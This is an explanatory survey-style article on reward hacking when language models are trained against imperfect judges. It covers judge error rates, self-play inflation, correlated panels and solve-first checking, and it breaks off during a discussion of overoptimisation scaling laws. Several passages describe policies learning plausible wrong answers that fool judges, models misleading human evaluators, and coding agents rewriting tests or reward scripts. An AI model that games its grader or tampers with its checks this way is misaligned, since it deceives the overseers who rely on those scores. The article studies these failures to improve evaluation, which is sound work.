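# Reward hacking and the difficulty of ungameable evaluation for open-ended language tasks

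## What judges of text do and how their errors are measured

In machine learning, reward hacking means raising the score used in training without improving the quality the score was meant to measure. Language models are open to it because much of their training depends on scores. After a model has learned to predict text, it writes answers, a grader scores them, and training shifts the model toward whatever scored well. There is limited room for reward hacking when the grader can compute the right answer. But a program can't do that for most of what people ask a language model, so the grader has to read the answer and judge it, as a teacher marks an essay. Such graders make mistakes, and a model trained against one for long enough can learn which wrong answers earn good scores.

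### Tasks with and without an answer key

One problem in GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school math problems, is to find how much Peter pays for 20 popsicles at 25 cents each and 4 ice cream bars at 50 cents each. The answer key lists 7 dollars, and a few lines of code can compare a model's final number with it.

A task is open-ended if there is no answer key that a rule could use to check the output. Examples include writing a short story about a lighthouse, or telling someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure whether ibuprofen is safe. Thousands of different replies could be good, and two replies that share nearly every word can differ in the one sentence that matters. Some tasks are only partly open-ended, such as a medical question for which doctors have written a list of criteria (a rubric), but somebody still has to read the reply to decide whether it meets them.

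### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy. The judge, which scores the policy's outputs, can be a person, a model built for scoring, or a general language model with grading instructions. In each round, the policy writes several outputs for the same prompt, which differ because language models pick their words with some randomness. The judge scores each output, and an update then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

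A common way to do the update is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which compares each output only with the other outputs to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, give the formula for the advantage of output *i*, meaning how hard the update pushes it up or down:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here *r* is the reward, μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the outputs to that prompt, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the policy writes four outputs, and the judge accepts two (reward 1) and rejects two (reward 0). The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the accepted outputs get an advantage of +1 and the rejected ones −1. A wrong output that the judge accepts also gets +1, so training reinforces it as much as a correct one. If the judge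 gives all four outputs the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

GRPO became popular in mathematics and programming, with rewards from answer keys and software tests. Using it on open-ended tasks only requires changing the source of the reward. The baseline runs in *MatrixReward* (2026), for example, use a single overall score from a judge instead of a checked answer.

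### Where the scores come from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, to predict those choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that people prefer one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

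$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In this formula *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the answer people preferred, *y_l* the one they rejected and *R* the reward model's score. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance. Training minimises the loss −log σ(*R*(*x*, *y_w*) − *R*(*x*, *y_l*)), averaged over all the pairs. The loss is about 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so training heavily penalises wrong orderings. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A score therefore helps predict which of two answers an annotator would pick, but a score of 7 by itself doesn't mean "correct" or anything else. The scores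 also reflect the annotators' habits as well as their knowledge.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces human annotators with an AI judge, often an LLM judge, which is a large language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between two. This is far cheaper, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that the policy is then optimized toward another model's approximation of human values, so it can learn to exploit that model's blind spots.

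Developers often add a brake, the KL penalty. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write the full objective as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{0}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

where π is the policy and π₀ the model it started from. The second term measures how far the policy has drifted: it averages, over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes each output than the starting model did. The constant β sets the price of drifting. The reason for paying it is that reward models often give high scores to poor text that looks unlike anything in their training data, and a policy that stays near its starting point produces less of that text. Not every training run uses the penalty.

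A judge can also steer a model's output without any training. In best-of-*n* selection, the model writes *n* answers, the judge scores them all, and the user sees only the top one. A larger *n* selects more strongly for whatever the judge scores highly.

### Real quality, human approval and training reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that people call "reward". In the ibuprofen question, real quality is whether the advice is right for a person on those tablets. Human approval is what an evaluator with a few minutes to spare thinks of the advice. The training reward, or proxy reward, is the number that the reward model returns. Developers settle for the proxy because it would cost too much to have people, whether careful experts or hurried evaluators, grade every output of a training run.

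A model can earn a high training reward for text that people dislike. Wen and colleagues cite an older summarisation model that trained on ROUGE, a score that counts words shared with a reference summary, and ended up writing barely readable summaries. Anyone who reads such output can see the problem and reject it. It is worse when people approve of text that isn't good, because the readers who would have to catch the problem have been fooled. Wen and colleagues found that human evaluators were fooled in this way after models went through ordinary training.

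Every judge makes errors, so its scores differ somewhat from true quality even before training starts. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation widens this gap by shifting the policy towards outputs that the judge overrates. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Authors differ on how strictly to define reward hacking. Wang and colleagues cite a strict definition, which requires that optimising the proxy reward lower the true reward. A looser definition also covers a policy whose quality stays the same while its score rises.

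Coding agents can also get a high score by tampering. An agent that can edit files may rewrite the tests that grade its program or overwrite the script that computes the reward. Tampering can work even if the original judge was sound, and the remedy is to use file permissions and isolated machines. A policy that writes medical advice or a story can affect its score only through its text, so any undeserved reward comes from a mistake the judge made in scoring that text.

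### Counting a judge's errors

Suppose a policy writes 100 answers, of which 60 are correct. The judge accepts 54 of the 60 correct answers, a true-positive rate of 90%, and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 30%. It accepts 66 answers in all, so the judge-truth gap, the share accepted minus the share correct, is 6 percentage points. This gap understates the judge's 18 mistakes because the 6 wrong rejections cancel out 6 of the 12 wrong acceptances.

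Suppose that after further training, 60 of the 100 answers are still correct and the judge still accepts 54 of them, but it now accepts 28 of the 40 wrong ones. The acceptance rate has risen from 66% to 82%, which looks like progress on a training chart, but the increase comes entirely from wrong answers, as the false-positive rate has risen from 30% to 70%. The acceptance rate is now 22 points higher than the share of answers that are correct.

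The two rates also determine how much a policy can learn when the errors are random. The average reward for a right answer is the true-positive rate, and for a wrong answer it is the false-positive rate. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the policy learns only from the difference between the two. If the difference is zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and if it is negative, they train the policy toward wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, a difference of 0.90. An LLM judge on the same set rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, a difference of 0.50.

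These figures are seriously limited because almost all published error rates, as Gupta and Joshi note, come from a fixed set of outputs, while outputs keep changing during training. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions with a range of LLM judges. One judge, Qwen3 8B, agreed fairly well with much stronger models on fixed answers (about 0.76 on F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1), but policies trained against it finished below where they started.

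### Four yardsticks for correctness, and how each can be wrong

Counting a judge's errors assumes knowing which answers are right. The gold standard is the more trusted measure that experimenters keep out of training and use to check the proxy reward. In practice, it is a hidden answer key, a stronger judge, a panel of judges, or experts with no time limit.

The cleanest way to measure a judge's errors is with a hidden answer key. Experimenters choose tasks that have a key, let the judge score answers without seeing it, and then use it to count how many accepted answers were right. They can only assume that the result carries over to medical advice or fiction, and this is hard to check because those tasks have no key.

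Answer keys also contain mistakes. *KisMATH* (2025) randomly sampled 1,000 GSM8K problems and found 11 wrong reference answers and 9 ambiguous questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used annotations that mark 88 of 997 questions as invalid, and their own expert then found 16 more. Even when the key is correct, the rule for matching answers to it can reject a correct answer. On the popsicle problem, where the answer is seven dollars, an automatic grader accepted 7 but rejected 7.00. Errors like these can change a whole ranking. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom on GSM8K to second from the top after the questions were revised.

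Benchmark builders also reuse old questions along with their errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced GSM8K errors into later benchmarks, including some used to test reward models and LLM judges. In one such set, the reference answer to a question about Japanese business etiquette incorrectly states that women should take the lead in meetings. One high-ranking reward model matched the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel think leaked test data or over-tuning to the benchmark could explain the difference. Either way, part of that model's score comes from reproducing those errors.

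Answer keys written by experts can also contain errors. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with solutions from the physicists who contributed them. The same formula can be written in many equivalent ways, and the researchers thought an LLM judge would introduce errors when matching answers, so they changed the questions to ask for numbers. They initially marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong, then checked with the contributors and found subtle errors in the human solutions. Astra had been right in each of those cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50. If the original key had been used as a training reward, it would have penalised correct answers. The errors were found only because Astra disagreed with the key, and there is little reason to recheck a wrong answer when the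 model and the key agree on it.

For tasks without an answer key, the usual substitute is a stronger judge. Plesner and colleagues rank an unattainable oracle first, then "golden" judges such as Claude Opus 4.6, then the cheaper judges that supply the training reward. The golden judges graded only the finished policies because of their cost. Opus cost about $133 per 1,000 tasks, compared with 45 cents for the small open model Gemma 4 26B. Two human reviewers checked 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no errors. This is reassuring but limited evidence, since a judge that errs 5% of the time would pass such a check about one time in thirteen.

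The larger worry is that the strong judge and the training judge may share a bias. If both favor a confident tone, a policy that learns to sound confident will improve on both. Bukharin and colleagues use the reward model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold standard in their simulated experiments, but it is also one of the models they successfully fool in their experiments on real systems. LLM judges can also miss things that specialists see. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), LLM judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66 at telling complete medical answers from incomplete ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and with clinicians' annotations as the reference.

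Why not ask several judges and take a vote? This works if they make different mistakes, and mostly they don't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and checked them against the majority view of 100 people per question. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

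where *k* is the number of judges and φ̄ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. On 51 questions all nine were wrong. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes. These were short classification questions, a long way from essays, but a test on pairs of answers, where the judges had to pick the better one, gave almost the same figure (2.0).

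Wen and colleagues say real quality is usually determined by human experts with as much time as they want, but extra time doesn't eliminate disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines about 61,000 verdicts by physicians on whether AI-written medical answers met given criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, mostly borderline ones. Replacing harsh or lenient graders would hardly help, because the physician's identity explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the question more than doubled the odds of a split, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Better-specified questions should therefore make expert verdicts somewhat more consistent, but the missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

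## Why judges accept wrong answers that look right

A small language model in training was asked how many pictures three people drew altogether if Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. It correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, and wrote the sum 5 + 8 + 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge model about five times its size, given the problem and the solution but no answer key, scored the solution 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was enough to accept it.

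*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives this answer as a sample of the policy's output at training step 57. Every step is correct except the last sum. The names match the problem, the steps are in the right order and the answer ends in the expected format, so the only way to catch the mistake is to do the addition. The judge's prompt asked only for a Yes or a No on whether the final answer was correct, and the score reflects how strongly the judge leaned towards Yes. Such a judge mostly scores how much an answer looks like a correct one. That is a reasonable shortcut for ordinary text, because answers that look right are more often right, but it works much worse on the output of a policy that earns its reward by looking right.

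### Errors the judge cannot see

Some errors can't be detected from the answer alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who wanted to know how much people usually pay to build another floor on top of their home. After looking up three passages, the system replied that they didn't contain enough information to tell, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, understandably, since a careful system should decline to guess when information is missing. The same judge flagged the reply once it could read the passages.

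Paying for a more expensive judge did little to prevent it from accepting wrong answers that look right. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on claims that should follow from a source text. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

Following the advice of a judge that lacks the relevant material can be worse than doing nothing. In an instruction-following test, a system's answers initially met 84% of the constraints, but only 70% after the system revised them on the advice of a judge that couldn't see the task. Telling the system to revise without giving it any advice raised the figure from 84% to 87%. Kumar and colleagues found nearly as much damage in a less extreme condition, where the judge saw the user's request but not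 the constraints.

In other cases the judge has the information it needs to catch an error, but fills in the missing step itself. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logical proofs, includes a problem with a rule that allows the conclusion "Controlled" to be drawn from the premises "Operational" and "Dispensers". One model drew this conclusion from the two premises without citing the rule. The step doesn't follow without the rule, so a formal proof checker rejected it. The LLM judges accepted it, presumably because the missing rule was easy to supply.

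A judge can also make the same mistake as the policy. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that language models are biased towards accepting wrong solutions that resemble the ones they would have written. Checking therefore helps less when the solver and the checker come from the same model family. It also helps less on questions of factual recall than on mathematics or logic, because a model usually can't work out a fact it hasn't learned by examining another model's answer.

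*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much LLM judges depend on knowing the right answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers. One question was how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's 2023 accounts, and the right answer is an expense of $7,875, of which $4,875 is still unpaid. The professionals then graded answers from six models. Another 40 math and reasoning questions from an older benchmark brought the total to 1,200 graded answers. Without a reference answer, the judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. On the rest, a judge can assess little except whether the working looks professional.

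### The lean towards acceptance

Most LLM judges lean towards accepting, though these weaknesses could in principle make them reject too much just as often. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured this on an open-ended task, writing feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts labelled the feedback from six language models, and 14 models then judged it. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

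Such a weakness is easy to overlook because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved every comment would have been right more than 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most errors, 53.5%, but it also accepted only 83.8% of the valid comments, the lowest share of any judge.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a similar lean in numerical ratings. Twelve judge models rated responses to 5,000 prompts one at a time, and the ratings bunched near the top of the scale, since most responses look strong when there is nothing to compare them with. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested the effect of giving judges a reference answer in three languages. Without one, the judges tended to give wrong answers too much credit. In the most extreme setting, adding a reference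 changed 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts, which shows how little some reference-free verdicts depended on the facts. On a subset with human annotations, the changes generally agreed with the humans.

Some judges accept few wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a math reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted just 2.0% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of right ones. A developer can make almost any judge stricter by raising its threshold, but the judge will usually reject more good answers as a result.

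### The judge-truth gap and its ceiling

The two error rates and the policy's accuracy determine how far a judge overstates quality. Write *a* for the share of answers that are correct, *t* for the judge's true-positive rate and *f* for its false-positive rate. The judge accepts a share *t* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, so its pass rate *p* is

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

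Subtracting the accuracy gives the judge-truth gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t)$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers that it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, so that *f* and *t* both equal 1. It then equals 1 minus the accuracy *a*, which is the share of wrong answers.

Because of this ceiling, a policy that is right 95% of the time can have a gap of at most 5 points, however gullible the judge is, while one that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 80 points. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that are hard for the policy, which are often the ones developers most want to train it on.

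The same judge can overstate one policy's quality and understate another's. For the judge in the earlier 100-answer example, which at first accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the two kinds of error cancel when 75% of the answers are correct. Below that the pass rate is too high and above it too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes to correct for this by estimating both rates on a sample with human labels. Solving the first equation for accuracy gives

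$$a = \frac{p-f}{t-f}$$

In that example, the formula recovers the true accuracy of 60% from the pass rate of 66%. Jain and colleagues use the same relation to estimate the error rates of all 14 judges and the quality of all 14 feedback writers together. With human labels for five of the writers, the estimates were off by at most 1.2 percentage points. Both corrections assume that error rates are stable. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and it fails when a policy trains against the judge.

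### Self-play on grade-school math

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tracked how the false-positive rate changed during training. The experiment used GSM8K and Qwen3 models, with the 4-billion-parameter version for the main results. In a self-play setup, the same model wrote the answers and judged them. In each of two rounds, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, and the judge scored them from 0 to 1 without a reference answer. Zhou then paired an answer that the judge accepted with one that it rejected, and trained the policy to prefer the accepted one using direct preference optimisation, which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. Zhou measured true accuracy on 1,319 test problems with an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge ever saw.

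The judge was already far too lenient at the start. The policy's accuracy was 0.209, the judge's true-positive rate about 0.964 and its false-positive rate 0.651, which gives

$$p = 0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 \approx 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716$$

Before self-play, the judge passed about 72% of the answers, but only 21% were right, and more than two thirds of the answers it passed were wrong. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy was 51 percentage points, out of a possible 79. After self-play, the judge passed 94% while accuracy was still about 20%, so the gap had grown to roughly 74 points, close to the maximum of 80. Models of four sizes, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, all ended with gaps between 53 and 64 points on a smaller, slightly easier set of questions.

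The correction formula would not have exposed this. Using the error rates from before training, it converts the final pass rate of 0.94 into an estimated accuracy of 0.92, but the true accuracy was 0.20. An evaluator who had carefully calibrated the judge at the start and relied on that calibration would have concluded that the training was very successful.

Zhou also ran a control that used exact match with the answer key as the reward instead of the judge's verdict. The inflation came from the judge's reward, not the training algorithm. Exact-match rewards didn't noticeably improve the policy's math either, so the flat accuracy under the judge doesn't mean that the judge prevented learning.

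Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no real change in accuracy, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. Little changed in the other two runs, so self-play evidently doesn't always lead to this kind of hacking.

The study's main weakness is how it kept accuracy low. Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of these problems when it can reason, which would limit the gap to about 7 points. Zhou suppressed the reasoning by requiring a short, structured answer, which held accuracy to 0.20. With normal reasoning, the gap was small. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, self-play produced no hacking. The headline numbers therefore come from a model that had to guess at problems it could have solved, and they shouldn't be read as a forecast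 for ordinary training on grade-school math.

Low accuracy does occur naturally on harder tasks, though. Zhou let a 1.7-billion-parameter model reason at length about recent programming problems, and about 70% of its valid programs still failed hidden tests. When the model judged its own programs, it accepted 44.5% of the failures. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 points. Under best-of-*n* selection, where the judge picked the program it rated highest out of 16, the gap grew to 59 points without any training, while the true success rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

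The wording of the judge's instructions mattered a great deal in this test. A Llama judge's pass rate for the selected programs was 11 points below their true success rate with strict instructions and 72 points above it with lenient ones.

### Panels of judges

After self-play on GSM8K, outside judges accepted most of the policy's wrong answers, which suggests that the policy had not simply learned the quirks of its own judge. The share accepted by a Llama judge rose from 48% to 57%, and by a Gemma judge from 76% to 92%, though neither had played any part in the training. A Qwen judge with 14 billion parameters, 3.5 times the size of the policy, accepted 77%. On 255 test questions, all three families newly accepted the policy's wrong answer, and on 117 of these, none of the three had accepted its answer before the training.

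Zhou also combined Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges into a panel that accepted an answer only if all three did. In the run most favorable to the panel, it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, barely fewer than its strictest member alone. The average over three runs was 65%.

There is a simple argument for why pooling judges can't remove a weakness that they share. Suppose the chance that judge *i* accepts a wrong answer, *q_i*, rises with the answer's plausibility *s*, and that the judges otherwise decide independently. A panel of *N* judges that requires unanimity accepts the answer with probability

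$$\Pr(\text{all accept} \mid s) = q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\cdots q_N(s)$$

As the policy learns to write more plausible wrong answers, each judge's probability of accepting them approaches 1, and so does the probability that all the judges accept them. Three judges that each independently accept a very plausible wrong answer 95% of the time will all accept it 86% of the time. Other sensible voting rules do no better. A majority vote, for instance, accepts every answer that a unanimous panel would accept, plus some that it would reject.

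A panel also catches fewer wrong answers than its judges' individual error rates would suggest, because the same wrong answers tend to look good to all of them. If half of all wrong answers look good, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest, then each judge accepts half of the wrong answers overall. All three would accept 12.5% of wrong answers if their errors were independent, but in this example they accept 36.5%. In Zhou's experiment, the three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent.

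The argument assumes that all the judges are more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible. It would fail if one of them ran the program or looked up the fact instead. Even if the argument holds, a panel can help before training starts. On the programming problems, three judges from two families accepted 26%, 45% and 60% of the wrong programs, and a panel that required all three to agree accepted 16%. That is better than any single judge, but still 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

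When Zhou trained a policy using the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A 14-billion-parameter judge that had no part in the reward also accepted more wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%.

Jain and colleagues tested a stricter voting rule on their programming feedback. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment if at least four judges marked it invalid raised that to 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. The rule is easy to adopt, but choosing the threshold of four required human labels, and the panel still accepted more than two thirds of the invalid comments.

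Agreement among judges is also weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. The nine judges that Kohli studied all agreed on 319 questions and were right on 90.9% of them. Nine equally accurate judges whose errors were independent would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Better ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct labels.

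Results on essays and other open-ended text look similar. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested the middle verdict of three LLM judges on several sets of graded text and found that it never beat the most accurate single judge. On ELLIPSE, a collection of essays with human ratings, it trailed by 12.8 points. The comparison somewhat favors the single judge, because the researchers picked the best one after seeing the results. On a set of medical replies where a separate grading model had made 92 errors, the three LLM judges repeated the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance.

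*CARE*, a method for combining judges' scores, assumes that judges share errors. It models each score as a mixture of true quality and common influences such as length or style, and is designed to separate them without any correct labels. This may help when the shared influence has a recognisable pattern, but it seems unlikely to help with 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, where the wrong answer differs from the right one by a single digit and has no distinctive style.

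### Committing to an answer first

Zhou's proposed remedy is to have the judge write down its own answer before using the candidate's, and accept the candidate's only if the two match. The candidate's solution can stay in view throughout.

Telling the judge to check more carefully was not enough. When it could see the policy's answer and was told to solve the problem independently and reject when unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The same model accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. Both figures come from a set of 128 questions, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate answer. On the full 1,319 test problems, it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones. A Llama judge that could barely tell right answers from wrong ones before improved almost as much.

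The remedy comes with a bound. A judge that accepts only matching answers can accept a wrong one only if its own answer is wrong too, and wrong in the same way. If the judge reaches its answer without influence from the candidate, then

$$f \le 1 - c$$

where *c* is the share of the questions in the test that the judge solves correctly. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should be at most 7%. The measured 1.2% is lower still, since two wrong answers to a math problem usually differ from each other. The bound also explains what went wrong with the instruction to check carefully. A rate of 71.9% is about ten times what an independent solver could produce, so the judge can't have been solving the problems independently, whatever its instructions were. The answer on the page had pulled its verdict along, an effect known as anchoring.

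Part of the improvement may come from the solving judge's higher token limit. In the Gemma runs, it could reason for up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), while the ordinary judge could write at most 256. A fair comparison would give both the same limit.

The solve-first check detected the hacking, and using the check as the training reward prevented it. Over three self-play runs, the solve-first judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 0.65 to 0.89. The policy's math accuracy stayed flat under both rewards, but with the solve-first check the training chart did not show a false improvement.

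The judge's own ability limits how well the bound works. In the programming test, committing to an answer first cut the best-of-16 gap of an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 points to 23. But the gap rose from 59 to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same dependence in a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A smaller Claude model wrote short Python programs in batches of eight, with the two highest-scoring programs used as examples for the next batch. Half of the score came from the judge and half from tests visible to the search, while separate hidden tests measured whether the programs worked. One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals, so that 1–2 and 2–3 become 1–3. The search settled on a program that also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which don't touch.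 The judge quoted the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored well but failed the hidden tests. When the judge had to solve the task first, both numbers fell to zero.

On a second task, reading durations such as hours and minutes from text, having the judge commit to its own solution first made results worse. The number of bad programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's solution accepted malformed input it should have rejected, and in one run the programs ended up exactly as correct as that solution, passing two thirds of the hidden tests while scoring 0.99.

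Gozel suggests testing for this in advance by having the judge attempt each task and running its answers against hidden tests, a check that cost pennies. Claude Haiku 4.5, which is smaller and cheaper than Opus, solved the interval task in all three tries and was hardly fooled by the bad programs, while Opus solved it once in three tries. The remedy may therefore have worked on that task partly by luck, because it relied on Opus committing to a right answer in the runs that counted. The evidence has other weaknesses. Two of the four tasks were too easy to show any effect, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

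Hardly anyone seems to use the method. Gozel examined the default judge prompts in eight popular evaluation toolkits and found 24 set-ups where it would make sense. None required the judge to commit to an answer before seeing the candidate's. Nine told the judge to work through the problem while looking at the candidate's answer, the approach with which Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Gozel traced all nine to a single prompt because they had kept its typing error.

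### Tasks with nothing to match

Having the judge commit to its own answer first works well when there is one right answer and answers are easy to compare. A judge of essays could write its own essay first, but two good essays on the same subject won't match. An exact comparison would reject nearly everything, and with a loose one the judge would again have to decide whether a text is good. Zhou's proof covers only answers that can match exactly, and Zhou leaves open-ended replies to future work.

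Some requests fall in between. If a user asks whether a person on blood pressure tablets can take ibuprofen, a judge could first commit to "not without checking with a doctor or pharmacist" and then compare that with the reply. This would catch a reply that gives the opposite advice, but it wouldn't catch a wrong dose two sentences later unless the judge had also committed to a dose.

Krumdick and colleagues come close to testing the idea on long answers. In one condition, they gave the judge its own earlier answer to the question as the reference. They measured the judge's agreement with experts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When GPT-4o had to choose the correct one of two answers to a question it couldn't answer itself, its agreement was 0.86 when given an expert's reference and 0.16 when given its own. A bad reference can also be worse than none. On questions GPT-4o could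 answer, agreement averaged 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with one the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

References from experts largely solved the problem in that study, and a small judge with an expert's answer could outperform GPT-4o without one. But they are slow to produce, as each finance question took about an hour to write and check. Model-written references are quicker to produce but less reliable. The researchers found that 15 of the 40 references GPT-4 wrote for the older benchmark's math and reasoning questions were wrong or badly reasoned.

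Even a correct reference can mislead a judge when many different answers would be acceptable. On news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that a judge with a good reference summary did no better than one that saw only the summary it was grading (0.552 against 0.565, where 0.5 is guessing). Giving the judge the original article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error, but adding the reference removed 82% of that gain. An accurate summary can leave out something the reference includes, and a judge that treats the reference as the answer key will count the omission as a mistake. The article was far more useful than the reference, and the judge didn't need all of it. With only the 11% of the text most relevant to the summary's claims, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full article.

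## How training finds and enlarges a judge's errors

A judge's error rate on a fixed test depends on what the test contains. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of wrong answers that cite an invented study and 10% of other wrong answers. If only 1% of the wrong answers in its test cite an invented study, its measured false-positive rate is 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 90%, or about 11%. In training, a wrong answer with an invented study earns a reward nine times as often as one without, so the policy writes more of them. By the time they make up 80% of the policy's wrong answers, the same judge accepts 74% of its wrong answers.

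### How much optimisation a reward model can take

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can move before errors like this outweigh the benefits of training. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score for its answers.

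Their measure of how much optimisation has taken place is the distance

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where π is the optimised policy, π_init the policy before optimisation, and the KL divergence the same quantity that the KL penalty charges for. For best-of-*n* selection it depends only on *n*, and equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* with natural logarithms. Picking the best of 4 answers gives a *d* of about 0.8, the best of 1,000 gives 2.4, and the best of 60,000 gives 3.2.

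The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-*n* and for reinforcement learning, the formulas that fitted it were

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

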